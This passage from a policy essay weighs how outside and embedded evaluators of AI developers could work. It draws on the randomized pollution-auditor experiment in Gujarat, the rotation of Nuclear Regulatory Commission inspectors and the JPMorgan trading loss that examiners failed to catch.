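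Outside auditors shorten the time between a violation and its discovery if they are willing to report what they find. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to make auditors more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories cut their pollution. This supports having the government assign testers, as the Beyer and Jacobs bill would, and raises doubts about the Illinois law, under which developers hire their own auditors. However, the researchers in Gujarat could recheck a reading with another instrument, and no instrument measures the danger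 of an AI model equally well.

Evaluators who work inside a company can find out about a new model while its developers are still using it internally, instead of waiting for a quarterly summary. But they can also come to see things as the company does, which is why the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years. Working on site also doesn't guarantee that inspectors see what matters. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London while dozens of government examiners were working at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of some of its reports to the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up when other reports showed the traders breaking their risk limits.
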